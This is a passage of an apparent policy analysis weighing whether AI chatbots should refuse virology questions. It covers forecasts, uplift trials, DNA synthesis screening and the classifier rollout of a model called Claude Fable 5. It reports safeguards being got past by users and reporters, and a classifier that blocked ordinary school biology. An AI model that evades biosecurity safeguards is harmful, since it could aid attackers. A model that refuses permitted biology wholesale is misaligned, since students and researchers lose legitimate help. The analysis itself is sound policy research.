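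The estimate with safeguards belongs to a different scenario, in which AI has enabled half of all non-experts to make a live virus. The median expert put the risk there at 1.25% a year. It fell to 0.4% if developers kept their most advanced models off public download and hardened them against attempts to bypass their safeguards, and if the law required synthetic DNA companies to screen their orders and customers. Together these measures would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added, or about 89%. The figure does not show how much of this reduction would come from the AI safeguards alone.

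The study's main result, a rise from 0.3% to 1.5%, puts N × Δp in the inequality at an estimated 0.012 extra epidemics a year. The other numbers are again invented. The table values each death at $1 million, assumes that closure stops half of the added misuse, and keeps the $1 billion a year in lost benefits from the earlier virology example.

| Deaths in one epidemic | H | N × Δp | s | Harm prevented a year | B | Close? |
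|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $100 billion | 0.012 | 0.5 | $600 million | $1 billion | No |
| 1 million | $1 trillion | 0.012 | 0.5 | $6 billion | $1 billion | Yes |
| 10 million | $10 trillion | 0.012 | 0.5 | $60 billion | $1 billion | Yes |

On these numbers, closure is justified only if the epidemic would kill more than about 167,000 people, so one that only just met the study's threshold would not justify it. For an epidemic that killed 10 million people, closure would be worthwhile unless the panel had overestimated the added risk by a factor of about 60 or more. The result therefore depends more on the death toll, which the panel was not asked to estimate beyond the study's threshold, than on whether the true rise in risk is 1.2 points or 0.5.

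There are good reasons not to rely on the exact figure of 1.2 points. People find it hard to tell a 0.3% chance from a 0.1% chance, and outcomes will give them little feedback. Even if 1.5% is right, there is a 98.5% chance that 2028 will pass without such an epidemic. Experts who attend workshops on AI and biosecurity may also be more worried than other biologists, although the generalists' similar answers reduce this concern. A world in which AI matches expert virologists would probably also have better open-weight models and design tools, so some of the added risk comes from sources that no chatbot provider could shut off.

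The Forecasting Research Institute's later study, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compared forecasts with the actual outcome of a laboratory trial of AI assistance. The generalists did better than the specialists in biosecurity and virology, and after seeing the results most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk for 2028. The 2025 panel's figures are reasonable evidence that informed people do not think the added risk is negligible, but they are too rough to decide a close case.

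### When the information is already public

Virologists publish their methods and results, and many of the papers are free to read. Critics of closure infer that an AI tool that repeats this work adds nothing, which would make Δp close to zero. Early evidence gave them some support. Trials in January 2024 found that AI tools gave no significant advantage over the internet alone, and *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) described the existing studies as early-stage and often speculative.

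The reply is that an attacker also has to find the right papers and understand them. Bostrom's concept of an attention hazard applies to finding them, and Esvelt told the Assembly that some of what skilled users drew out of language models was extremely difficult to find through Google. Oliver Crook, an Oxford researcher who builds biological design tools, told Science|Business in 2023 that chatbots can simplify opaque academic language, making it far easier for early-career researchers to understand.

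Published papers also limit the harm closure does, because they can substitute for a chatbot's answers. A virologist who already knows where to look loses some time when a chatbot refuses, but can still find the information. The people who depend most on the chatbot are those who cannot yet use the literature unaided, including both students and would-be attackers.

If the danger lies in published papers, developers could also try leaving those papers out of a model's training. A 2023 preprint with Esvelt as lead author claimed that removing a tiny part of the scientific literature would eliminate nearly all of the risk, but his 2025 slides described the approach's efficacy as untested. The papers would also remain public, so anyone could still give them to a model.

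### Skill at the laboratory bench

Making a laboratory procedure work takes tacit knowledge, the skill that comes from practice and that written instructions fail to convey. Nazish Jeffery of the Federation of American Scientists told Science|Business that the average person lacks the necessary laboratory know-how, which takes several years to acquire. More recent advances have not removed this barrier. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes a study, published in August 2026, in which AI designed the genomes of 16 working viruses that infect bacteria, but cautions that many hard practical steps remain between a prediction on a screen and anything dangerous.

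History also gives the objection some support. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to produce and release anthrax in Tokyo, but failed even though it had a PhD-trained virologist. Anthrax hardly ever spreads between people, so a successful attack would have killed many people without causing a pandemic. Jonas Sandbrink, a biosecurity researcher at Oxford, has speculated that the cult might have done much better with an AI laboratory assistant. This is plausible but impossible to check.

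Crook replies to Jeffery that he worries more about scientists with PhD-level training who gain access to fields outside their own than about high-school students. These scientists already have much of the bench skill that the public lacks, so better answers could take them further.

In a 2025 trial, AI gave novices no clear advantage in the laboratory. SecureBio and RAND studied transcripts from the trial and, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, found that the AI models frequently gave incorrect advice, which suggests that missing tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, and machines may take over some of the manual work. Hindustan Times reports that earlier in 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks linked GPT-5 to a largely automated laboratory and tested over 36,000 reaction mixtures, though people still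 had to keep the laboratory running.

The institute's forecasters treated laboratory skill as one obstacle among several. They predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold gain from AI, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would only double. This seems a fair way to treat the objection, which lowers Δp a lot for complete beginners but much less for trained biologists.

But the reply also implies that closure would do more harm to legitimate users. If Crook is right, the answers matter most to biologists working just outside their specialty, who often have excellent reasons to ask. Esvelt's premise that few members of the public need such answers is true, but it is little reassurance when the most deserving users have the same training as the likeliest attackers.

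### Controlling the DNA instead of the answer

Another objection is that, although the danger is real, controls belong on materials. Laboratories routinely order custom DNA by sending a genetic sequence as text to a specialist company, which builds the molecule and ships it. In gene-synthesis screening, the company first compares the order with sequences linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, and checks the customer's identity and whether they have a legitimate use for the DNA. It can then fill the order, ask questions, refuse or alert the authorities.

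Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026), writing for the biosecurity organization Sentinel Bio in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, call synthetic DNA an outstanding chokepoint for governing biotechnology. By 2030, they want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. They also want legitimate customers to keep buying DNA cheaply and easily. If that worked, screening would do better than closure on B, because a vaccine researcher could ask a chatbot anything and still receive the DNA.

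Screening of DNA orders has failed badly in the past. Esvelt described a test in which 36 of 38 suppliers shipped DNA from a dangerous virus to a customer who had no reason to need it. The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* argues that screening must become mandatory and the technology must improve, since it works best on threats that resemble known ones. In October 2025, researchers reported that some AI-redesigned proteins could evade the screening software in computer tests. The software's suppliers released fixes before the paper appeared.

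Screening in the United States began with voluntary private efforts after scientists synthesized a virus in 2002, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). In April 2024 the White House required anyone with federal life-sciences funding to buy only from suppliers that screened. That framework relied heavily on trust because suppliers attested publicly to their own compliance, according to guidance from Rutgers University. An executive order of May 2025 directed agencies to revise or replace the framework, but a tighter standard under the old rules was still due on October 13, 2026. Less than two weeks before that date, Ram (2026) wrote in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had not issued the promised guidance.

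The replacement came on November 5, 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main terms:

- Recipients of federal life-sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the individual letters of a genetic sequence, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified.
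- Suppliers must check who their customers are, report suspicious orders and hold their records for eight years or more, up from three under the 2024 framework.
- Benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use.

A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

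NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, considers this a workable system with a large gap, because it does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Many suppliers may screen everyone anyway, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and a lone attacker is unlikely to have federal funding. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* describes a bill, introduced in January 2026, that could close the gap by directing the Commerce Department to require gene-synthesis providers to screen all buyers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects that conditions on access to the American market could spread screening abroad without a treaty.

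The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in favor of mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). AI companies have an interest in another industry carrying some of the burden, but OpenAI and Anthropic still restrict biology in their own tools.

Good screening by suppliers would weaken the case for closing the subject but might not defeat it. Suppose screening stopped 90% of the extra epidemics in the earlier table, leaving 0.0012 a year. If each epidemic killed 10 million people, closing the subject would still prevent $6 billion of harm a year, well above the $1 billion it costs. If each killed 1 million, closure would prevent only $600 million, and the provider should leave the subject open. The American rules are incomplete and not yet fully in force, so a provider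 cannot assume that a supplier will stop someone its chatbot has helped.

### Lone attackers and states

*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) describes RAND's August 2026 strategy, which proposes nine measures to manage access to dangerous information, disrupt access to materials, detect signs of misuse and deter people from attempting it. RAND counts public health preparedness as a form of deterrence, presumably because an attacker gains less from an outbreak that health services can contain.

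Steph Guerra, the report's lead author, told Owens that AI has not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology. But in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) argues for building the layers before the capabilities become undeniable or an attack demonstrates them.

The strategy covers attackers ranging from lone individuals to groups with state backing, and its layers are unlikely to work equally well on all of them. A state can hire specialists, make its own DNA and run its own AI models, so a chatbot's refusal would barely slow it down. It also has territory, trade and a government to lose, which makes deterrence possible. A lone attacker may expect to die or escape detection, so threats may have little effect, but lone attackers depend on other people for tools and materials. An estimate of N for a public chatbot should therefore count mostly individuals and small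 groups, since a state's weapons program would gain little from the answers.

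## Do AI answers change what people can do in biology?

The case for stopping AI tools from answering virology questions depends on uplift, meaning how much their help increases what people can do. Researchers look for uplift by giving the model an exam, asking specialists to probe it, comparing people who work on paper or at a computer with and without its help, or making the same comparison in a laboratory.

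A benchmark is an exam for AI models, with fixed questions that developers can cheaply repeat on every new model. A model that gets the questions wrong is unlikely to help anyone who asks them. A high score shows only that the model has the knowledge. A person would still have to ask the right question, spot a wrong answer and act on a right one.

In expert probing, specialists question the model for hours or days and judge how much its answers would help someone with bad intentions. They can follow up on surprising answers and may notice dangers that no exam writer thought of. But the result depends on a few people's judgment, and usually nobody attempts the same work without the model for comparison.

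Controlled trials can measure whether an AI tool changes what people can do in biology. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the tool, give everyone the same tasks, and treat the difference in results as uplift. Trials with paper or computer tasks show whether people can get useful knowledge from the tool, and laboratory trials also show whether they can put it into practice. No ethics board would let participants make a dangerous pathogen, so even laboratory trials use harmless stand-ins, and researchers have to infer how much the tool would help someone create a pandemic.

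### The studies of 2023 and 2024

The first study to attract wide attention was a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023) describe how three groups of three or four non-scientists spent an hour asking chatbots, including GPT-4, how someone might cause a pandemic, and then reported what they had learned. The researchers concluded that once scientists credibly identify a pathogen that could cause a pandemic, language models will make it widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training.

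The exercise could not support such a broad conclusion. The usual criticism is that no group worked with a search engine alone, so nobody could tell how much the chatbots had added. Participants could also search the web on their own devices during the hour, which makes the chatbots' contribution even harder to isolate. Nobody checked whether the participants could have acted on what they read. Soice and colleagues call it a qualitative exercise and acknowledge that it lacked detailed records and repeated prompts.

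In January 2024, RAND published a study that compared using language models with using internet search alone. Thirty-six people in small teams played attackers and drew up plans over seven weeks, working up to 80 hours each. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two language models. Expert graders scored the plans slightly lower for teams with one model and slightly higher for teams with the other. Neither difference was statistically significant, meaning chance alone could easily have produced it. All the plans had serious flaws. The teams used public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to answer, so the results reflect the answers an ordinary user could get at the time more than the knowledge the models contained.

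OpenAI reported a larger trial the same month. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course, and gave half of each group access to GPT-4 as well as the internet. On a ten-point scale, the experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 higher for completeness than the experts with only the internet. For the students, the differences were 0.25 and 0.41. None of these differences was statistically significant.

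The MIT exercise lacked a comparison with internet search, as critics of the early studies say, but the other two studies included one. Their main weakness was size. With about 25 people in each arm, only a large effect can be distinguished from chance. The experts in OpenAI's trial gained more than the students, which fits Crook's view that scientists working outside their own field are the greater worry, but the groups were too small for this result to be reliable.

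### Scores on the Virology Capabilities Test

By 2025, models had improved so much that their exam results looked very different. That April, SecureBio and its partners published the Virology Capabilities Test, the troubleshooting exam from the forecasting study. It leaves out explicitly hazardous material. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a version with 279 questions, 172 of which require images.

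Virologists with internet access scored about 22% on questions matched to their specialties, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, reports that o3 outperformed 94% of the virologists.

The experts' low average reflects both the difficulty of the questions and the way they are scored. Each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer counts as correct only if it selects all the true ones and none of the false ones. Someone with a 75% chance of judging each statement correctly would get a five-statement question right only about 24% of the time (0.75⁵). A person can therefore score 22% and still know a good deal of virology, and a model scoring twice as high does not mean that it knows twice as much.

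Companies used to rely on exams like this to rule out danger, since they could argue that a model scoring below experts would be of little help to an attacker. METR points out that models now beat experts on most biology exams, so the exams can no longer rule out danger. But high scores do not show that a model is dangerous either. Specialists wrote the questions in technical language, and a novice whose experiment fails may not know enough to describe the problem. *Beam Model Technical Report* accordingly treats a score on the test as a measure of practical knowledge, not of the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish.

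### Novices at a computer

If a model can answer virology questions better than a virologist, someone with no training might be able to make use of its answers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this with 57 people who had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten, from fields such as English and philosophy, took written tests over two months, alternating between working with AI and without it. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. Each typically did one longer computer task, either with AI or without. Participants with AI could use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

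AI made a large difference to novices' test scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with AI, higher than the experts' 22.2%. On a similar exam about human pathogens, AI raised their score from 10.4% to 41.3%, while experts scored 31.0%. Experts still outscored novices using AI on a molecular biology exam, 32.5% to 25.3%.

The researchers found that AI multiplied the odds of a right answer by 4.16 overall (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. That is a big gain, but the novices with AI were still wrong far more often than right.

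On several exams, the models scored higher by themselves than novices did using them. The best model scored 49.2% on the molecular biology exam, almost twice the score of the novices using AI. Many participants seem to have lost points by doubting good answers or not asking for help that was available. People may get better at using the models with practice, so uplift could rise even if the models stayed the same.

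One result bears on the argument that published papers already contain the dangerous knowledge. For a long virology design task, the researchers gave every participant the published paper that described the underlying method. Scores were statistically similar, at 58.2% for the group without AI and 53.4% for the group with it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that participants who had been given the paper needed to read it rather than search for it. If so, much of the AI's value in other tasks may have come from finding the right source, as Bostrom's idea of an attention hazard would predict. The evidence is weak, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task and the models refused some requests.

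The comparison with experts also needs some caution. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had different time limits. Most of the people who took the written tests were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for good results. They had little reason to cheat, but also little reason to keep searching the literature when it became frustrating, as a determined attacker might.

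According to the paper's abstract, 89.6% of participants with AI reported little difficulty getting the information they wanted despite the models' safeguards. But the figure counts participants who gave no indication of difficulty in what they wrote, which is a weaker claim. Some of them may never have been refused, since many of the exam questions were about ordinary laboratory work.

### Novices in the laboratory

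The largest laboratory trial so far took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Active Site, a research nonprofit, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Both groups had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory.

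Participants attempted five tasks in standard molecular biology. Three formed a core series that modeled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus that cannot replicate by itself. The researchers gave safety training and stated the goal of each task, but participants had to work out the procedure and choose the materials themselves. The AI group could use the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safeguard classifiers switched off. The scientists who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

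Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). Forecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute had expected 27% of the AI group to succeed.

The trial provides fairly good evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025, but it had so few successes that it provides hardly any evidence against a small or moderate one. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks proved much harder. They calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If AI had tripled the odds, the chance would have been 73%.

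Results on the individual tasks suggest a modest benefit. In cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80% and 63%, a statistically significant difference. According to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the AI group also did better on three other tasks, by three to six percentage points, and slightly worse on assembling DNA. The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of these, more people completed the step in the AI group than in the internet group.

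The researchers pooled these partial results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimate that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A factor of 1 means no effect, so the interval runs from a lower chance of success to more than double the chance. They put the probability of any benefit at about 86%. Because they chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, it deserves less weight than the main analysis, which they had specified in advance.

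Participants' habits may help explain why strong exam scores did not lead to strong laboratory results. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to hold a pipette. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to the models. Heavier use of AI did not predict success in cell culture. Between weeks two and eight, participants with AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped them.

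The trial could understate or overstate how much AI would help a real attacker. An attacker could spend longer than eight weeks, practice more with the tools and use newer models. But the participants had advantages an attacker might lack: they received a working laboratory and an inventory of materials, did the steps as separate tasks and used models with no classifiers to block answers. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as an estimate of the worst case.

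### Missing skill or wrong advice

Some readers took the laboratory result as proof that chatbots can't give people the tacit knowledge that biology requires. Others thought the models of mid-2025 were not good enough. These explanations lead to different forecasts, because bench skill will still be hard to teach through a screen next year, whereas the next model may give better advice.

In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND published *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of the trial's transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They focused on the DNA task, where participants had to choose the right pieces from a supplied set before starting any bench work. They picked this step because it is purely computational, so a language model ought to help with it.

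Many people in the AI group failed because they chose the wrong materials or method, which the original records did not show. In those records, 56 of the 60 people who requested materials had requested the correct ones, but only 12 finished the task, so clumsy bench work seemed to be the reason. However, many of the 56 had also requested incorrect pieces, and their notebooks showed that they then used those. In their last attempt, 27 people used an incorrect combination, and four more chose an unsuitable method. Of the 29 who could still have succeeded, 12 did, so the success rate at the bench was as high as 41%, compared with the 21% implied by the original count.

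Better advice might have helped quite a lot. If all 60 had made the right choices and 41% had succeeded, about 25 people would have finished, or 32% of the whole AI group. In fact, 16% of the AI group finished, compared with 18% of the internet group. The 32% estimate is optimistic, since the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench, and it covers only one of the five tasks.

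Rodriguez and colleagues found that models released in 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes in the transcripts and handle badly worded questions better. The researchers expect future trials to find more uplift. That is reasonable, but it is based on the newer models' answers, not on what people have done with them. At least some of the 17 people who chose correctly but failed would probably have failed even with perfect advice.

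### What developers claim for the models of 2026

Developers describe their newest models as much more capable than the ones in these trials. In August 2026, Anthropic explained why it restricts biology in Claude Fable 5, in a statement quoted by Hindustan Times. It said the model could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and provide operational support on others, and that the same abilities could help someone develop a medical treatment or a biological weapon. Anthropic also treats several of its models, including Mythos 5.1, as having reached CB-1, the lower of its two thresholds.

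Anthropic has some trial evidence for these statements. In a 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4.5, biologists with doctoral-level training who used the model scored 1.97 times as high on a written virology task as colleagues who had only the internet. In the company's trial of Mythos Preview, 33 participants with a similar level of training wrote plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with AI averaged 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.37 for those without, but the graders considered none of the plans fully viable.

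Both gains are larger than the 1.4 times that Hong and colleagues estimated for novices doing laboratory work. However, both gains were measured on written work by trained people, and nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with trained biologists. A plan that scores 0.64 may be no more likely to work than one that scores 0.37 if each contains a single fatal mistake.

A company can treat a model as dangerous because it cannot rule out significant uplift, even if it has not measured any. OpenAI did this in July 2025, when it first applied its High safeguards for biology, to its ChatGPT agent. It said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Anthropic used classifiers on Mythos Preview as a similar precaution.

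Outside reviewers have also criticized Anthropic's published evidence on Mythos 5.1. They agreed that the model was unlikely to have crossed CB-2, the higher threshold, but thought this conclusion depended too much on the subjective judgment of a small number of people, possibly fewer than ten. Only three experts gave feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers estimated that human participants in one automated test had two to ten times the model's resources, which may have made the model look weaker than it was. Anthropic had let outsiders examine a nearly final version of the model for several other risks, but disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological risks.

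These criticisms imply that Anthropic may be underestimating its models, while the laboratory trial implies that exams and written tasks overestimate them. The company also has a commercial reason to overstate its models' abilities, because describing a model as better than experts is good advertising, and a commercial reason to understate them, because a higher risk classification obliges it to block paying customers. Outsiders therefore cannot correct for bias by assuming that developers always exaggerate or always play down the danger, and would need to see independent results.

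### Alarming answers in the press

The New York Times (April 2026) and the Wall Street Journal (July 2026) published accounts of worrying answers that AI tools had given in biology. Such reports are good evidence about safeguards. If a provider has chosen to block a subject and a reporter still gets a full answer, the transcript alone proves that the safeguard missed a question it should have blocked.

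A transcript is much weaker evidence of uplift, because most readers cannot tell whether the answer is correct. The models in the 2025 laboratory trial often gave wrong advice, which sometimes delayed the participants. An expert can judge whether an answer is plausible, but plausible procedures regularly fail in biology. A responsible newspaper also has to leave out the details that other specialists would need to check the answer.

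A correct answer might add nothing to what a search engine would have found in the same hour. The MIT exercise did not test for this, and neither does a newspaper that interviews a chatbot without running a comparison. The person asking may also be unable to carry out the advice. Reporters tend to print the most striking exchange they have, and readers seldom learn how many dull or mistaken answers came before it.

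A transcript can also look harmless even if the model's answers provided uplift. The clearest benefit in the laboratory trial was in cell culture, a routine skill that biologists use to study cancer and make vaccines. Advice on keeping cells alive wouldn't alarm anyone, but it may have helped participants more than any of the models' more ambitious suggestions.

### Evidence that could settle the question

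A decisive trial would have to use current models. Four new frontier models came out while Active Site was running its trial, according to METR, and the results appeared about six months after the last session. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR, proposes running laboratory trials roughly every six months and using them to check the quicker exams that developers run before each release. Finding people who can run such a trial is harder than paying for it. The 2025 trial took a team of four more than a year of dedicated work. It cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $400,000 for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for another biology exam, LAB-Bench.

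The trial would also have to be large enough for the effect in question. A standard approximation for the number of people needed in each group is

n = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (q − p)²,

where p is the success rate without AI and q is the rate with it. The constant 7.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, and a 5% chance of reporting one when there is none. If 5% of people succeed without AI, as in the 2025 trial to within a couple of points, the numbers are as follows.

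| Success rate with AI | Gain | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 1.4 times | about 2,200 |
| 10% | 2 times | about 430 |
| 20% | 4 times | about 70 |
| 25% | 5 times | about 50 |

Active Site's trial, with just over 75 people in each group, was about the right size to detect a fourfold gain. Confirming a 1.4-fold gain on the full sequence would require more than 4,000 participants, which is hardly practical. Researchers could instead choose easier tasks, allow more time or count intermediate steps, all of which would produce more successes to compare. But success on easier tasks would be weaker evidence of whether anyone could complete the whole sequence.

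Future trials should include people who already have some training, such as graduate students and scientists working outside their own field, a group that Crook worries about. A METR author argues for piloting such studies now, but acknowledges that experts are harder to recruit and that success in new research is harder to define.

Both 2026 trials of novices barred the control group from using any language model, so they measured the uplift from AI in general. A provider deciding whether to close a subject needs to know how much its own model adds to everything else an attacker could use, including open-weight models. Researchers could measure this by adding a third group with internet access and the best open-weight model.

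Even an excellent trial would leave the chance of success without AI unknown. Trials measure how many times more likely people are to succeed with AI, while the inequality for closing a domain uses Δp, the absolute rise in the chance of success. Converting one to the other requires the chance without AI. In the earlier virology example, closure broke even at a Δp of 1 in 50,000. If an attempt without AI has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a pandemic, AI would have to triple that chance before closure was worthwhile, which is slightly more than the upper end of the range that Hong and colleagues estimated for a typical task. If the chance without AI is 1 in 10,000, AI would only have to multiply it by 1.2, and their central estimate of 1.4 exceeds that.

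No experiment can measure that baseline, so a single trial will not settle every case. Some results would still change the minds of most people who reason this way. If a quarter of novices completed the core sequence with a current hosted model, and only 5% did so with the internet and the best open-weight model, it would be hard to argue that the hosted model's answers add nothing. If biologists with some training, enough time and the newest models did no better than a well-equipped comparison group, and the trial was large enough to rule out even a doubling of the success rate, providers would have good reason to allow much of what they now block.

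## Where the line runs inside biology

Blocking questions about how to create a pandemic is not enough to keep an AI tool from helping someone create one, because few attackers would ask so plainly and most of what they would need to know is biology that other people use to prevent and treat disease. Wherever the provider draws the line, the tool will refuse some well-meaning people and probably answer some attackers.

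### Knowledge that vaccines and weapons share

The term "pandemic creation" describes an outcome, but many of the questions a chatbot receives are years of work away from any outcome. As with the live vaccines mentioned earlier, the same answer can help both a vaccine maker and an attacker.

Medicines raise the same difficulty. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a high blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating components of a snake venom that makes blood pressure crash. Gene therapy is another example, because doctors use modified viruses to carry working genes into a patient's cells. Anthropic tested whether its models could predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of such a virus's outer shell, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. The company called the results promising for gene therapy, but warned that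 malicious users could use the same ability to design dangerous viruses.

A subject's name is a poor guide to how dangerous questions about it are. Virology includes the eradication of smallpox and the treatment of HIV, and most questions about either are of little use to an attacker. Cell culture sounds harmless and is used in nearly all biomedical research, yet it was the skill AI seemed to help novices with most in the 2025 laboratory trial. A provider that excludes virology will therefore block many safe questions and still answer some that would help an attacker.

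### Benign, dual-use and harmful questions

Anthropic sorts biology requests into clearly benign, dual-use and clearly harmful. As a safety margin, it blocks questions at the edge of the benign group even though they are probably harmless. The table gives illustrative examples of how this applied to Claude Fable 5.

| Kind of question | Example | Fable 5 at launch, June 2026 | Fable 5 after the August change |
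|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly benign | What a blood test result means | Often blocked | Usually answered |
| Safety margin | A harmless question that resembles dual-use research | Blocked | Blocked, but the margin is narrower |
| Dual-use | How to design a molecule for a new drug | Blocked | Blocked |
| Clearly harmful | How to make a pathogen spread more easily between people | Blocked | Blocked |

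The safety margin exists because classifiers make mistakes, especially on questions close to the boundary. If Anthropic put the boundary exactly where dual-use questions begin, some of those questions would get through. The company instead sets it among benign questions, so that most of the mistakes involve harmless ones.

A provider can narrow the margin by improving the classifier to separate benign from dual-use questions more accurately, which does not reduce safety. It can also keep the same classifier and move the boundary, which lets more harmful requests through. Users would see fewer blocks either way, so they could not tell from their own experience which change the provider had made.

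Dual-use questions are the hardest to decide about, because classifying them more accurately does not help. A perfect classifier could identify a drug design question as dual-use, but someone would still have to choose whether the public should get an answer.

### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries when it released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. When a classifier flagged a question in Anthropic's own apps, the system passed it to Claude Opus 4.8, which lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

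One of Anthropic's two reasons for closing so much of biology was that its own assessments indicated Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant uplift, meaning capabilities that the person "could not find anywhere else". The published trials cannot support a claim that strong. Falling back to a weaker model makes sense only if the claim is at least roughly true, because otherwise an attacker could get answers as good as Fable 5's from a rival model.

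The other reason was that Anthropic estimated that finishing the classifier first would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. With a crude classifier, it could release the model at once to programmers, lawyers and others who rarely ask about biology. It expected many false positives and accepted them. The first major revision came about eight weeks after launch, so people with biology questions waited roughly as long as everyone would have waited otherwise.

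Anthropic said that Fable 5 handled 95% of cases across all users without rerouting them. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on outside tests of the model, reports that the testing company Vals AI found refusal rates of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions. Both figures can be right, because most people use a chatbot for other things. The article also reports that on a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with Opus 4.8 as a fallback for the questions it refused, and 55.56% when Vals AI counted each refusal as a failure. Opus 4.8 must therefore have correctly answered nearly two-fifths of the exam. The weaker model was a good substitute on exam questions, at least for users whose software had the fallback switched on.

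A small test in June showed how crude the boundary was. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* reports results for 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic exam for AI models, 15 in each of eight subjects. Fable 5's classifier blocked 43 of them, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The classifier blocked all 15 questions in high-school biology, 11 in virology, 9 in college chemistry and 8 in college medicine, but none in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security.

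One blocked question was about what happens to the energy that electrons give up in the electron transport chain, the process by which mitochondria supply a cell with energy. Another was about natural selection in giraffes. The classifier blocked school biology at a higher rate than virology, but with 15 questions in each subject, a gap that large would turn up about one time in ten even if the classifier treated the two alike. There is stronger evidence that it blocked most of the questions in both subjects, which suggests it was reacting to biology in general.

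Users complained and joked about the blocks. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* quotes one who said that Fable 5 still wouldn't explain how babies are made, and reports that some sessions stopped mid-task. A user could trigger a block without typing anything about biology, because the classifiers also check files, search results and anything else the model reads. Behnam Neyshabur, a former principal scientist at Anthropic, mocked the model on social media for turning away people who use AI to study cancer.

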